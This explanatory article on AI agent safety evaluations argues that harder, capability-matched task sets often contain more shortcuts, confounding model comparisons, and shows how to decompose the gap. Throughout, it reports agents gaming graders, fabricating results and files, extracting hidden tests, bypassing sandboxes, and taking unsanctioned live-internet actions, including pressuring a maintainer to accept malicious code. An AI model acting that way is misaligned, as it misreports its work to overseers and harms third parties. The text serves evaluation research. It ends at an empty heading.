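# When harder agent tasks also offer more shortcuts: a confound in safety comparisons matched to model capability

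## Background: why evaluators match tasks to a model's ability, and what can go wrong

A safety comparison of AI agents measures how often each agent takes harmful, forbidden or dishonest actions while working on a set of tasks. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a shell, files or a browser, over many steps. Tasks that are hard for a weak agent are easy for a strong one, which then has little reason to cheat. Evaluators therefore often want to give each model tasks near the limit of its ability. But harder tasks may also come with a scoring script that the agent can read, wider permissions, a network connection or a faulty test. If the stronger agent then misbehaves more often, the cause may be either the model or these differences in the tasks.

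### What an agent evaluation consists of

In an agent evaluation, an evaluator gives a model a task and some tools, lets it work in a sandbox (a computer environment closed off from other systems) and scores the result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. A task is one test, with its inputs and success criteria. A trial, or run, is one attempt at a task. A grader is the logic that scores some part of the attempt. The agent harness is the software that lets the model act by carrying out its tool calls and returning the results. The evaluation harness, or test harness, is the code and files that set up the task, run the agent and score its work. Some of those files can end up in folders that the agent can read or even change.

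*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a typical run. The harness creates the input files and points the agent to a written specification. The agent calls a shell or Python, reads the output and repeats until it finishes or fifteen minutes have passed. It saves its answer in an output folder. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the correct answer on hidden data and records a pass or a fail. A separate rule-based check then searches the log of every command, file read and file write for exploits.

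Thaman keeps the two scores separate because a run can be both correct and exploitative. In one task, the agent had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte service log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 model listed the folder, found a metadata file that the specification had not mentioned, and copied the precomputed identifiers from it in two calls. Thaman counted the run as both a success and an exploit.

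The metadata file gave o3 a shortcut, meaning a way to get credit or reach the goal that the task's author did not intend or has forbidden. Reward hacking is the broader name for getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the setup instead of doing the intended task. Evaluators define cheating slightly differently. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as going outside a task's scope or breaking its explicit rules to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model knew or should have known that it did.

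At AISI, a language model reads and labels each run, and the cheating rate is the share of runs with at least one cheating attempt. This automated monitor misses some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. The unsafe-action rate is a more general measure, the share of all runs in which the agent takes an action that the evaluator counts as harmful, forbidden or cheating.

An evaluator who records only whether a model succeeded can badly misjudge its ability. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The estimate was about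 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, over 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) when it excluded them. METR regarded none of the three numbers as robust.

### Why one task set for every model can mislead

Evaluators can compare the conduct of two models by giving both the same tasks under the same conditions, but a fixed set of tasks gets easier as models improve. Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year. A model that can honestly solve 80% of the tasks needs a shortcut only for the rest. It may still take shortcuts on other tasks to save effort, as o3 did with the log file, but honest work now succeeds on most of the set.

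A clean record on such a set is weak evidence that a model behaves well. On the standard tasks in Thaman's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit. On harder versions with the same shortcuts, their exploit rates were 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, but the rate rose in all thirteen models tested. Thaman concludes that evaluations have to get harder as models become more capable for a low exploit rate to be reassuring.

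Studies on fixed task sets also give conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more. *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long projects, compares scores on tests the agent can use while working with scores on held-out tests, and finds a smaller gap in stronger models. This gap partly measures competence, since a weak agent that honestly writes a brittle program will show one too. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, could not rule out that reward hacking had moved to harder tasks than theirs. AISI found no clear trend with capability in its cybersecurity tests. NIST, however, cites an experiment with deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks in which more capable models generally cheated more. Strong models may cheat less when they are capable enough to solve the task honestly, and lose that advantage when no honest solution exists. This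 is only a plausible reading, because the studies used different models and different definitions of cheating.

### Capability-matched task sets

If a stronger model's misconduct doesn't show up on easy tasks, evaluators can give that model harder ones. In capability-matched task sets, each model gets its own tasks, chosen so that all the models succeed about equally often. METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is convenient for choosing these sets because it expresses a model's ability as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

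Suppose an older model has a time horizon of one hour and a newer one a horizon of eight hours. Their success rates might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | One-hour tasks | Eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 5% |
| Newer model | 95% | 50% |

If both models got one-hour tasks, the older model would struggle and the newer one hardly ever would. On eight-hour tasks, the newer model would struggle and the older one would almost always fail. The matched design gives the older model one-hour tasks and the newer model eight-hour tasks. Each then fails about half the time when it works honestly, and each has roughly the same reason to look for a shortcut.

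Matching tasks to a model's ability makes sense because an evaluation without hard tasks would miss the situation in which much of the known misconduct occurs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. But matching may leave the two models with no tasks in common. The evaluator then has to assume that a one-hour task and an eight-hour task differ in difficulty and in nothing else that affects conduct.

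### How model and task content change together

A comparison is confounded when another factor varies with the thing being compared and independently affects the outcome. For example, a delivery company might send its best drivers through narrow city streets and its beginners along quiet country roads. At the end of the year, the best drivers' vans have the most scratches. A manager who ranks drivers by scratches will wrongly conclude that experience makes people careless, when the narrow streets caused the scratches. The routes confound the comparison because the company assigned them by skill.

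Capability matching also assigns tasks by skill, deliberately giving more capable models harder ones. But if the eight-hour tasks also contain more shortcuts than the one-hour tasks, the newer model has more opportunities to cheat than the older one. A higher unsafe-action rate could then mean that the newer model is more inclined to cheat, or that the two models are equally inclined and only the tasks differ. If the harder tasks instead had better-protected graders, the bias would run the other way, and the newer model would look more honest than it is.

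For example, suppose an easy task asks the agent to write a short program that checks whether the dates in a file are valid. The workspace contains only the instructions and the file, and the grader runs outside the sandbox on dates the agent never sees. A hard task asks the agent to clean a dataset, select features, split the data, train a model and report its accuracy. Its workspace also contains the script that decides whether the submission passes.

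The hard task resembles one of Thaman's, which shows how much a script's location can matter. In that task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script and worked out that the script never loaded the trained model. It then wrote made-up but plausible accuracy figures into the report and saved an empty file in place of the trained model. The submission passed every automated check in the workspace, and only a recomputation on hidden data exposed it.

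Suppose the older model does the easy task a hundred times and the newer model does the hard task a hundred times. The newer model games the scoring script in twenty runs, and the older model does nothing wrong. The older model had no script to game, so its record would almost certainly have been clean whatever its tendency to cheat, unless an attentive monitor had caught it searching unsuccessfully for the grader. The newer model had more work to do and could also see the scoring code. We can't tell from these two hundred runs how many of the twenty cases are due to the model, how many to the amount of work and how many to the script.

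### Open shortcuts, difficulty pressure and disposition

A raw unsafe-action rate depends on three separate things, and it helps to distinguish them before writing a formula.

An open shortcut is one that the task's files, tools and permissions make possible, whether or not a given model finds it. The readable checking script in the hard task is an open shortcut even for an agent that never looks at it. Agents have far more open shortcuts than chatbots because, as NIST points out, being able to run code gives a model many new ways to reach a solution that nobody intended. A task set's shortcut availability is the share of its tasks that have at least one open shortcut.

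Difficulty pressure is the increase in a model's use of shortcuts caused by the honest route being harder, with the shortcuts unchanged. For example, in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more at the word game Wordle when they had fewer guesses but the same shortcuts available. The pressure depends on the model as well as the task, since the same eight-hour job may be hopeless for one model and routine for another. Evaluators match tasks by success rate to try to equalize this pressure across models.

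Some evidence suggests that this pressure is reflected in models' internal activity. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and Stein, 2026) used everyday stories, none of them about cheating, to find a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, this signal rose over the turns before a hack, and subtracting a moderate amount of it made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less. The link was weaker in GPT-OSS-20B, where the signal distinguished runs with hacks from honest successes but not from honest failures. Two models with equal success rates may therefore not be under equal pressure to cheat, because they can respond differently to failing.

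Disposition is how readily a model takes unsafe actions when the task, the opportunity and the difficulty are the same. It is usually what people want to learn from a safety comparison, and models seem to differ greatly in it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents the same ten categories of work, most with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 the highest, 77.9%. Differences in task content cannot explain that range, but it might partly reflect how hard each agent found the work. The paper lists task difficulty, file and network permissions, and the grader's ability to detect invalid submissions among the factors that still need study.

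Even when models are given the same tasks, each has to find a shortcut before it can use one. One *CheatBench* task asks the agent to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Phan and colleagues count an attempt to read or use that file as cheating. They don't count merely noticing the metadata. On the same examples, two earlier models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than three current models did, and cheated less often once they had found one. The earlier models may have found fewer clues only because they were less skilled at exploring a file system, so only the difference in how often models cheated after finding a clue bears directly on disposition.

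## Deciding what the comparison should measure

Before comparing two agents, an evaluator has to decide what the comparison is for. The aim might be to learn which model behaves better on a particular job, which is more inclined to misbehave, or which will do more harm in the work people actually give it. These questions require different tasks, and their answers can favor different models.

### The unsafe-action rate as a product

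Let *p* be the shortcut availability of a task set. Let *r* be a model's use rate, the share of its runs on tasks with an open shortcut in which it uses one. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model can act unsafely only by using a shortcut, and that the evaluator runs every task equally often. Then:

unsafe-action rate = *p* × *r*

In the following invented example, a weaker model works on an easy set and a stronger model on a hard set.

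| | Weaker model, easy set | Stronger model, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs on tasks with an open shortcut | 200 (*p* = 20%) | 600 (*p* = 60%) |
| Runs in which the model used a shortcut | 20 (*r* = 10%) | 36 (*r* = 6%) |
| Unsafe-action rate | 2.0% | 3.6% |

The stronger model used available shortcuts less often than the weaker model did. Its overall unsafe-action rate was still almost twice as high because it had three times as many opportunities to use them.

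The simplification leaves out unsafe actions on tasks without an open shortcut, where an agent can still delete the wrong folder or search for a grader it can't reach. If *q* is the unsafe-action rate on these tasks, the full formula is *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *q*. With *q* at 1% for both models, the totals would be 2.8% and 4.0%, so the stronger model would still look worse.

### Splitting the gap between the models

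Demographers have long dealt with the same problem. A town full of pensioners can have a higher death rate than a town full of students even if its residents are healthier for their age. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two such rates into a part due to the make-up of the populations and a part due to the rates within each group. In economics, *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets* (Oaxaca, 1973) and *Wage Discrimination* (Blinder, 1973) later used regression to split wage gaps in a similar way, though neither cited Kitagawa.

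Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the two methods give identical results when the outcome is yes-or-no, the explanatory variables are categories and the regression is an ordinary linear one. The agent example has the right kind of data, since each run is either unsafe or not and each task either has an open shortcut or doesn't. An evaluator can therefore use Kitagawa's version, which needs only the rates and no regression. With 1 for the weaker model and 2 for the stronger, the gap is:

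*p*₂*r*₂ − *p*₁*r*₁ = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) × (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/2 + (*r*₂ − *r*₁) × (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2

The first term is the difference in availability, weighted by the average use rate. The second is the difference in use rates, weighted by the average availability. In the example they come to:

- **Availability:** 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032, or +3.2 percentage points
- **Use rates:** −0.04 × 0.4 = −0.016, or −1.6 percentage points

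They add up to exactly the gap of 1.6 points, because the mixed products *p*₂*r*₁ and *p*₁*r*₂ cancel when the brackets are multiplied out. The extra shortcuts in the hard set account for more than the whole gap, but the stronger model's lower use rate offsets half of their effect.

Averaging the two models' figures is a convention. An analyst could instead weight the difference in availability by the weaker model's use rate, which gives +4.0 points for availability and −2.4 for use. Weighting it by the stronger model's use rate gives +2.4 and −0.8. Kitagawa's three-part version reports the interaction between the two differences separately. With the weaker model as the reference, it gives +4.0 for availability, −0.8 for use and −1.6 for the interaction. The signs for availability and use are the same in every version, but the sizes vary enough that an evaluator should state which version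 a published figure comes from.

### What the use rate still mixes together

The evaluator measured the weaker model's 10% on easy tasks and the stronger model's 6% on hard ones, so the difference between them can reflect disposition, difficulty pressure or both. The −1.6 points therefore don't show that the stronger model has the better disposition.

Two models' observed shortcut rates don't show which model is more inclined to cheat if task difficulty affects them differently. Suppose the weaker model would use a shortcut in 8% of runs if the honest route were easy, and the stronger model in 4%. If pressure from difficulty adds two percentage points to each, the observed rates are 10% and 6%, and the stronger model really is less inclined to cheat. The observed rates would be the same if both models started at 4%, but the weaker model's tasks were further beyond its ability, so that pressure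 added six points to its rate and two to the stronger model's. They would also be the same if the stronger model were more inclined to cheat, starting at 5% while the weaker model started at 3%, and pressure added one point to the stronger model's rate and seven to the weaker model's.

Matching the sets by success rate may fail to rule out such cases, because evaluators match success over the whole set, while the use rate comes only from the tasks with an open shortcut. In the example, those are a fifth of the weaker model's tasks. The model could succeed on 50% of its set overall but on only 20% of the tasks with a shortcut. If the stronger model succeeded on 50% of tasks both with and without a shortcut, the two sets would look matched, but the weaker model would be under much more pressure on the tasks where it could cheat.

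The use rate also depends on other factors, including how good a model is at finding shortcuts. Shortcuts differ, yet an answer file in the working folder and a subtle flaw in a scoring program each count as one open shortcut. The rate also depends on how cheating is defined. NIST bases its definition on the evaluator's intent and treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue. A use rate based on that definition can include runs in which the model broke no rule it could have known about.

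Researchers who study wages and health face the same difficulty. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, splits each gap into two parts. It attributes one to differential exposure, where groups differ in their social circumstances, and the other to differential vulnerability, where the same circumstances affect groups differently. However, it notes that the second part also includes the effects of unobserved factors. In wage studies, if the data record only years of schooling, the part of a gap that looks like discrimination may partly reflect worse schools. For agents, difficulty is the unobserved factor unless the evaluator measures it separately.

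### Which decision each question serves

A company choosing a model for an existing agent job, with fixed files and permissions, should compare the models' **conduct on identical tasks**. Both models then have the same shortcuts available, so any gap comes from how often they use them. The company has no reason to correct for difficulty. If the stronger model cheats less because it can do the work honestly, that is a real advantage on this job.

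*PropensityBench* (2025), a comparison of this kind, tested models on one shared benchmark and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between their safety scores and their ratings on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the highest-rated models, was among the most prone to unsafe behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less so. Different task sets can't explain this result, but it doesn't show how the models would compare if the tasks were equally hard for each of them.

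When models are compared on identical tasks, the results also depend on which tasks the evaluator chooses. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that different benchmarks lead to contradictory conclusions about safety. In one check, agreement between benchmarks, including one that measures harm done in pursuit of a goal, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, indistinguishable from chance. A company choosing a model should therefore test candidates on tasks close to the job the model will do.

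A developer who wants to know whether a new training method made a model more or less inclined to misbehave needs a different comparison, one of **conduct at equal difficulty and with equal opportunity for misconduct**. So does a researcher asking whether misconduct grows with capability, or anyone deciding whether to trust a model with new powers. They all need to know the model's disposition, because they want to predict or change what it does beyond the tasks in the test.

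*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) explains why a simple rate is not enough here. It distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities, which are its systematic tendencies to behave in particular ways. Evaluators usually measure a propensity as an average over many prompts, but that average depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark. When the situations differ in difficulty, the average also reflects capability as well as propensity.

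Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' alternative builds on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty separately. In its standard form, the chance of success is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is ability, *b* is difficulty, *a* sets how sharply the chance changes with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability always raises the chance of success, but too much or too little of a propensity such as risk aversion can lower it, so they multiply two such curves to get a band of values in which success is likely. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks.

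The researchers kept their multiple-choice questions easy so that lack of ability would not affect the results. This is a sensible way to isolate a preference for risk or for the colour red, but it suits cheating less well. Evaluators matched tasks to ability to put models under pressure, and easy questions remove that pressure. For agents, the comparison needs tasks that are hard for both models and offer them the same shortcuts.

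Regulators also have reason to ask about disposition. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, lists capabilities, propensities and affordances separately, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers have to examine all three when they identify risks. Affordances are roughly what a model's tools and permissions let it do. Comparisons between models can matter under the code because a provider need not publish a summary of its safety report on a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". The code also lists control of confounding variables as one way to show that an evaluation is sound. A provider that compared two models on task sets with very different shortcut availability would have trouble showing that it had controlled for them.

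Someone deciding whether to release a model, what permissions to give it or how closely to monitor it needs to know **the total harm to expect from the work it will do**. For each kind of work, the expected harm is the number of runs × *p* × *r* × the average harm per unsafe action, and the total is the sum over all kinds of work. The values of *p* and *r* have to come from that work or from tasks much like it.

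How often a kind of request occurs can matter as much as how a model responds to it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies models' failure rates by each kind of request's frequency in real use. If a model refuses 90% of requests for sexual content and 90% of requests for violent or extremist content, the expected frequency of harmful output still differs about tenfold between the two, because one kind of request is much more common. Severity matters too. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* points out that a benchmark is of limited practical use if it counts an unnecessary notification the same as sending $10,000 to the wrong account.

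### Do a stronger model's extra opportunities count?

Defenders of capability-matched sets can argue that the extra shortcuts reflect real use, because people give stronger models harder work and wider permissions. If the hard set has three times as many tasks with open shortcuts, it may resemble the jobs that the stronger model will get, in which case correcting for shortcut availability would hide a real danger.

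Good evidence supports the first half of this claim. *Learning curves*, an Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026), examined which models people choose for which tasks. Claude.ai users chose Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of models, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks. Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points for every additional $10 in the hourly wage for the work, and by 2.8 points among developers using Anthropic's API. Wages are only a rough measure of difficulty, but the pattern is what the objection predicts.

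The evidence on permissions is less direct. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Wide permissions are therefore common, but this doesn't show that stronger models get wider ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study that linked agents' growing autonomy to experienced users' trust in the agent, the more ambitious tasks they set it, and improvements in the product. Some of the extra opportunity would therefore have come even without a stronger model.

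The objection is correct for forecasts of harm. If 60% of the stronger model's real jobs have an open shortcut and it takes the shortcut in 6% of those, 10,000 jobs will produce about 360 unsafe actions, compared with about 200 for the weaker model in 10,000 of its own jobs. Someone planning for the consequences should expect more unsafe actions from the stronger model, whatever the reason.

But the forecast holds only if the hard set resembles real work. Evaluators choose tasks that a model fails about half the time, and few businesses would knowingly give an agent work it fails that often. Most jobs also have no scoring script for the agent to read. If only 30% of the stronger model's real jobs had an open shortcut and it still used the shortcut in 6% of those jobs, its unsafe-action rate would be 1.8%, slightly below the weaker model's 2.0%. The objection supports using tasks that represent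 real work, which the tasks in a capability-matched set may or may not do.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried a more direct method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after the model's release. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce real conditions closely enough.

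The same study shows how much results can differ when the work changes but the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages that users had sent to GPT-5.2 and messages that users later sent to GPT-5.4 itself. The largest difference in any category was about 2.5-fold. That would be enough to reverse the ranking in the invented example, even though both sets of messages came from ordinary chats with successive models.

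Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems, and an unreleased model could do real damage if it acted on live ones. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. When the imitator could consult the original session, the code and a store of past tool responses, among other aids, a detector mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost as often as it would have by guessing. The researchers warn that people may use a more capable model differently from past models, and that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what models can access, which are the changes the objection is about. A forecaster who expects a new model to get wider permissions has to include tasks with those permissions, since the old records contain few or none.

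The objection fails for claims about disposition, because people decide to give the stronger model riskier work, and their decision is not evidence about the model's disposition. The delivery company that sends its best drivers through narrow streets should budget for more scratches, but it has no reason to call those drivers careless. The decomposition also can't show where the extra opportunities came from. The availability part is +3.2 points whether users chose the harder work or an evaluator happened to leave more scoring scripts readable.

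Confusing the two claims can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a company sees unsafe-action rates of 3.6% for the stronger model and 2.0% for the weaker one, takes this as proof that the stronger model is less trustworthy, and gives the hard tasks back to the weaker one. If the weaker model still used 10% of open shortcuts, its unsafe-action rate on those tasks would be 6.0%. The actual rate could be higher because the tasks are harder for it, or lower because it might find fewer of the shortcuts, so the company would have to test or estimate it. Restricting permissions may work better. If the company closed enough shortcuts that only 20% of the hard tasks still had one, and the stronger model still used 6% of them, its unsafe-action rate would fall to 1.2%.

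## How harder tasks come to contain more shortcuts

In the invented example, 60% of the hard tasks had an open shortcut, compared with 20% of the easy ones. Real task sets can differ in the same way, because evaluators who make a task harder usually change something else about it too. They may ask for the best possible score instead of a correct answer, and let the agent see how the score is calculated. They may give the agent a larger system, with more tools and a network connection, or require more steps. Any of these changes can open new shortcuts, although some hard tasks are also harder to cheat on.

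### Visible scoring

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, reports how often OpenAI's o3 reward hacked on two of METR's task collections. It did so in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research and engineering tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run.

Both rates come from the same model, so a difference in disposition can't explain the gap. If an evaluator had tested one copy of o3 on HCAST and another on RE-Bench, believing they were different models, the copy on RE-Bench would have looked 43 times as prone to cheating.

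METR suggests three possible causes. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have led the model to consider doing so. RE-Bench tasks may also be more difficult. Finally, the two collections use different scaffolding (the agent harness).

The comparison can't show how much each cause contributed, because all three may differ between the collections. If visible scoring alone made o3 ten times as likely to cheat, difficulty and scaffolding together would need to explain only a further factor of about 4.3, but the two rates would fit equally well if difficulty accounted for the factor of ten and the other two causes for the rest. More runs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these accounts. To isolate the effect of visible scoring, the researchers would have had to hide the scoring function in some RE-Bench tasks, or reveal it in some HCAST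 tasks, and change nothing else.

The researchers also looked for cheating differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, they picked out runs with suspiciously high scores, and where these involved reward hacking, they read every run from the same family of tasks. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so there they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a monitor to flag suspicious runs, which they then reviewed. Reading every run turned up far more cases than high scores alone, because many attempts at cheating had failed. Some of the 43-fold gap may therefore come from the more thorough search on RE-Bench. But the search could explain the whole gap only if the monitor missed about 42 of every 43 cases on HCAST. In a small trial on another model's runs, the monitor caught four of the five cases that either method found.

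Scaffolding is also a serious candidate, because a change in wording can greatly affect how often a model reward hacks. In a small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, o3 hacked in all ten runs of one task, but in only three of ten after the author added an instruction more specific to the situation. Other instructions have had little effect. The same author found that clarifying the task did not help, and METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. Even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 reward hacked in 14 of 20 attempts.

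Hiding the scoring code doesn't remove every shortcut. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) suggests that such openings are common. It audited 1,860 command-line agent tasks from five benchmarks by asking three frontier models to look for hacks without giving them the scoring code. The audit found successful or attempted exploits serious enough to count as hacks in 409 tasks, or 22%. Because the models were told to cheat, this figure is closer to an estimate of how many tasks contain shortcuts than of how often agents use them. An evaluator who treats every task with a hidden grader as free of shortcuts will therefore underestimate *p*.

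### Wider tools and permissions

Hiding the grader also helps little if the agent can find the answer elsewhere. NIST distinguishes grader gaming, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring, from solution contamination, in which it obtains information that improperly reveals the solution. Network access makes contamination much easier. NIST found models using the internet to look up walkthroughs for hacking challenges and newer versions of the code in programming benchmarks.

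In July 2026, AISI published an analysis of cheating by five models in its cybersecurity tests. Each test hides a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers, in a simulated environment, and the model has to find it by hacking. The rules limit what the model may attack and how. The institute didn't prompt any model to cheat, but all five tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

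| Model | Runs with a detected cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, a rate with a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, the order of the three OpenAI models means little.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models cheated mostly by attacking systems outside the target and searching the internet, and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the most. Anthropic's models tended to bypass the sandbox's restrictions, and Claude Mythos Preview also had a particularly high rate of violations that fit none of the main categories.

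These differences matter because the methods depend on different permissions. A model without a network connection can't search the web for a solution, however inclined it is to cheat. Cutting the connection would probably lower the OpenAI models' cheating rates more than the Anthropic models', unless the OpenAI models switched to another method, which they might well do, since AISI sometimes saw a model try several methods in one run. An evaluator who widens permissions only on the hard tasks may therefore raise some models' rates a lot and others' very little.

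AISI had mistakenly made one task impossible to solve. The model working on it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if its infrastructure had been less secure. One case can't show how much the impossible task and the access to the open internet each contributed, but this particular attempt could not have happened without that access.

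The July analysis pools its tasks, so it doesn't show whether the harder ones came with wider permissions. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a hard task with wider permissions. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent works through an attack over many steps. It gave the agents open internet access to let them download tools and to match the access a capable human attacker would have. It used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

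In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

The evaluation allowed all the models internet access, so that doesn't explain why Mythos 5 did this more often than the others. But internet access would distort a comparison with an older model that the institute had tested only under tighter network controls.

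In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but some agents broke the limits even when they had the instructions they needed. Even a comparison between models on these ranges is fair only if the faulty prompts were spread evenly among the models.

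The shortcuts also changed during the evaluation. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse accounts and other material it had created, and later agents found and used them. The later agents therefore had a shortcut that the first one lacked and that nobody at the institute had added to the task. Someone who counted the shortcuts before the first run would have missed it.

### More steps, and steps of a new kind

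Longer tasks give an agent more chances to cheat, even if every step is alike. If the chance of cheating is 1% at each step, the chance of cheating at least once is about 2% over two steps, 5% over five and 7% over seven. Longer tasks may also contain kinds of steps that shorter ones lack.

The chained tasks in Thaman's benchmark have up to seven steps, which the agent must complete in order, and later steps use files from earlier ones. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps and moderately higher for chains of three or four. They jumped at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven. If each step carried the same risk of an exploit, the rate would have risen steadily with chain length.

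Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first the agent can't check for itself. In the first four steps of the data-processing tasks, for example, the agent cleans raw records, validates them, extracts features and trains a model, and it can confirm that its files have the right format and that the counts agree. At the fifth step it reports how well the model performs, and the grader compares the report with results on data the agent can't see. The other task families have a similar fifth step, such as running a program under a memory limit that only the grader checks. An agent that can't tell whether its honest work will pass has more reason to make up a plausible result.

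Chained tasks also contain shortcuts that a single-step task can't have. The most common exploit was fabricating the intermediate files that later steps need, which let agents skip demanding early work. Longer chains can therefore offer more shortcuts and also increase the pressure that comes from difficulty.

Suppose an evaluator matches tasks to ability by giving a weaker model chains of three steps and a stronger model chains of six. Only the stronger model reaches a step with a hidden check. Because o3 cheated more in long chains than in short ones, the model given six steps would probably cheat more often even if both models were copies of o3.

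The evidence for a jump at exactly five steps is weak, however. Thaman ran only five chains of each length per model, or 65 across the thirteen models, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to about five of those 65. A difference of a few chains could make a steady rise look like a jump. If hidden checks were driving the cheating, we might also expect another rise at the sixth step, which has one too, but none appeared.

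The content of the steps seems to matter as well as their number. Thaman also built chains from small tasks such as comparing version numbers, where an agent can easily check its own work. The average exploit rate on these chains was 2.3% at length five. These steps also take less work, so the lower rate may be due to easier tasks as well as to the absence of a hidden check. The rate still rose with length, which suggests that extra steps can lead to more cheating even when the agent can check all of them.

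Real projects can be far longer than seven steps. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents several hours, gives three reasons why reward hacking is harder to prevent at that length. First, an agent has time to inspect the files and test possible shortcuts, and several attempts took at least 30 to 40 steps. Second, graders that check the work in several ways have more parts that an agent might read or interfere with. Third, cheating often uses fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than honest work. Attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task.

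Shortcuts save tokens, which adds to the pressure that difficulty creates, while more time and complicated graders make shortcuts easier to find or more numerous. But a complicated grader can still be secure. The researchers found at least one attempt to cheat in 15 of the 20 tasks they audited, and none of the attempts earned credit.

### When harder tasks are harder to cheat on

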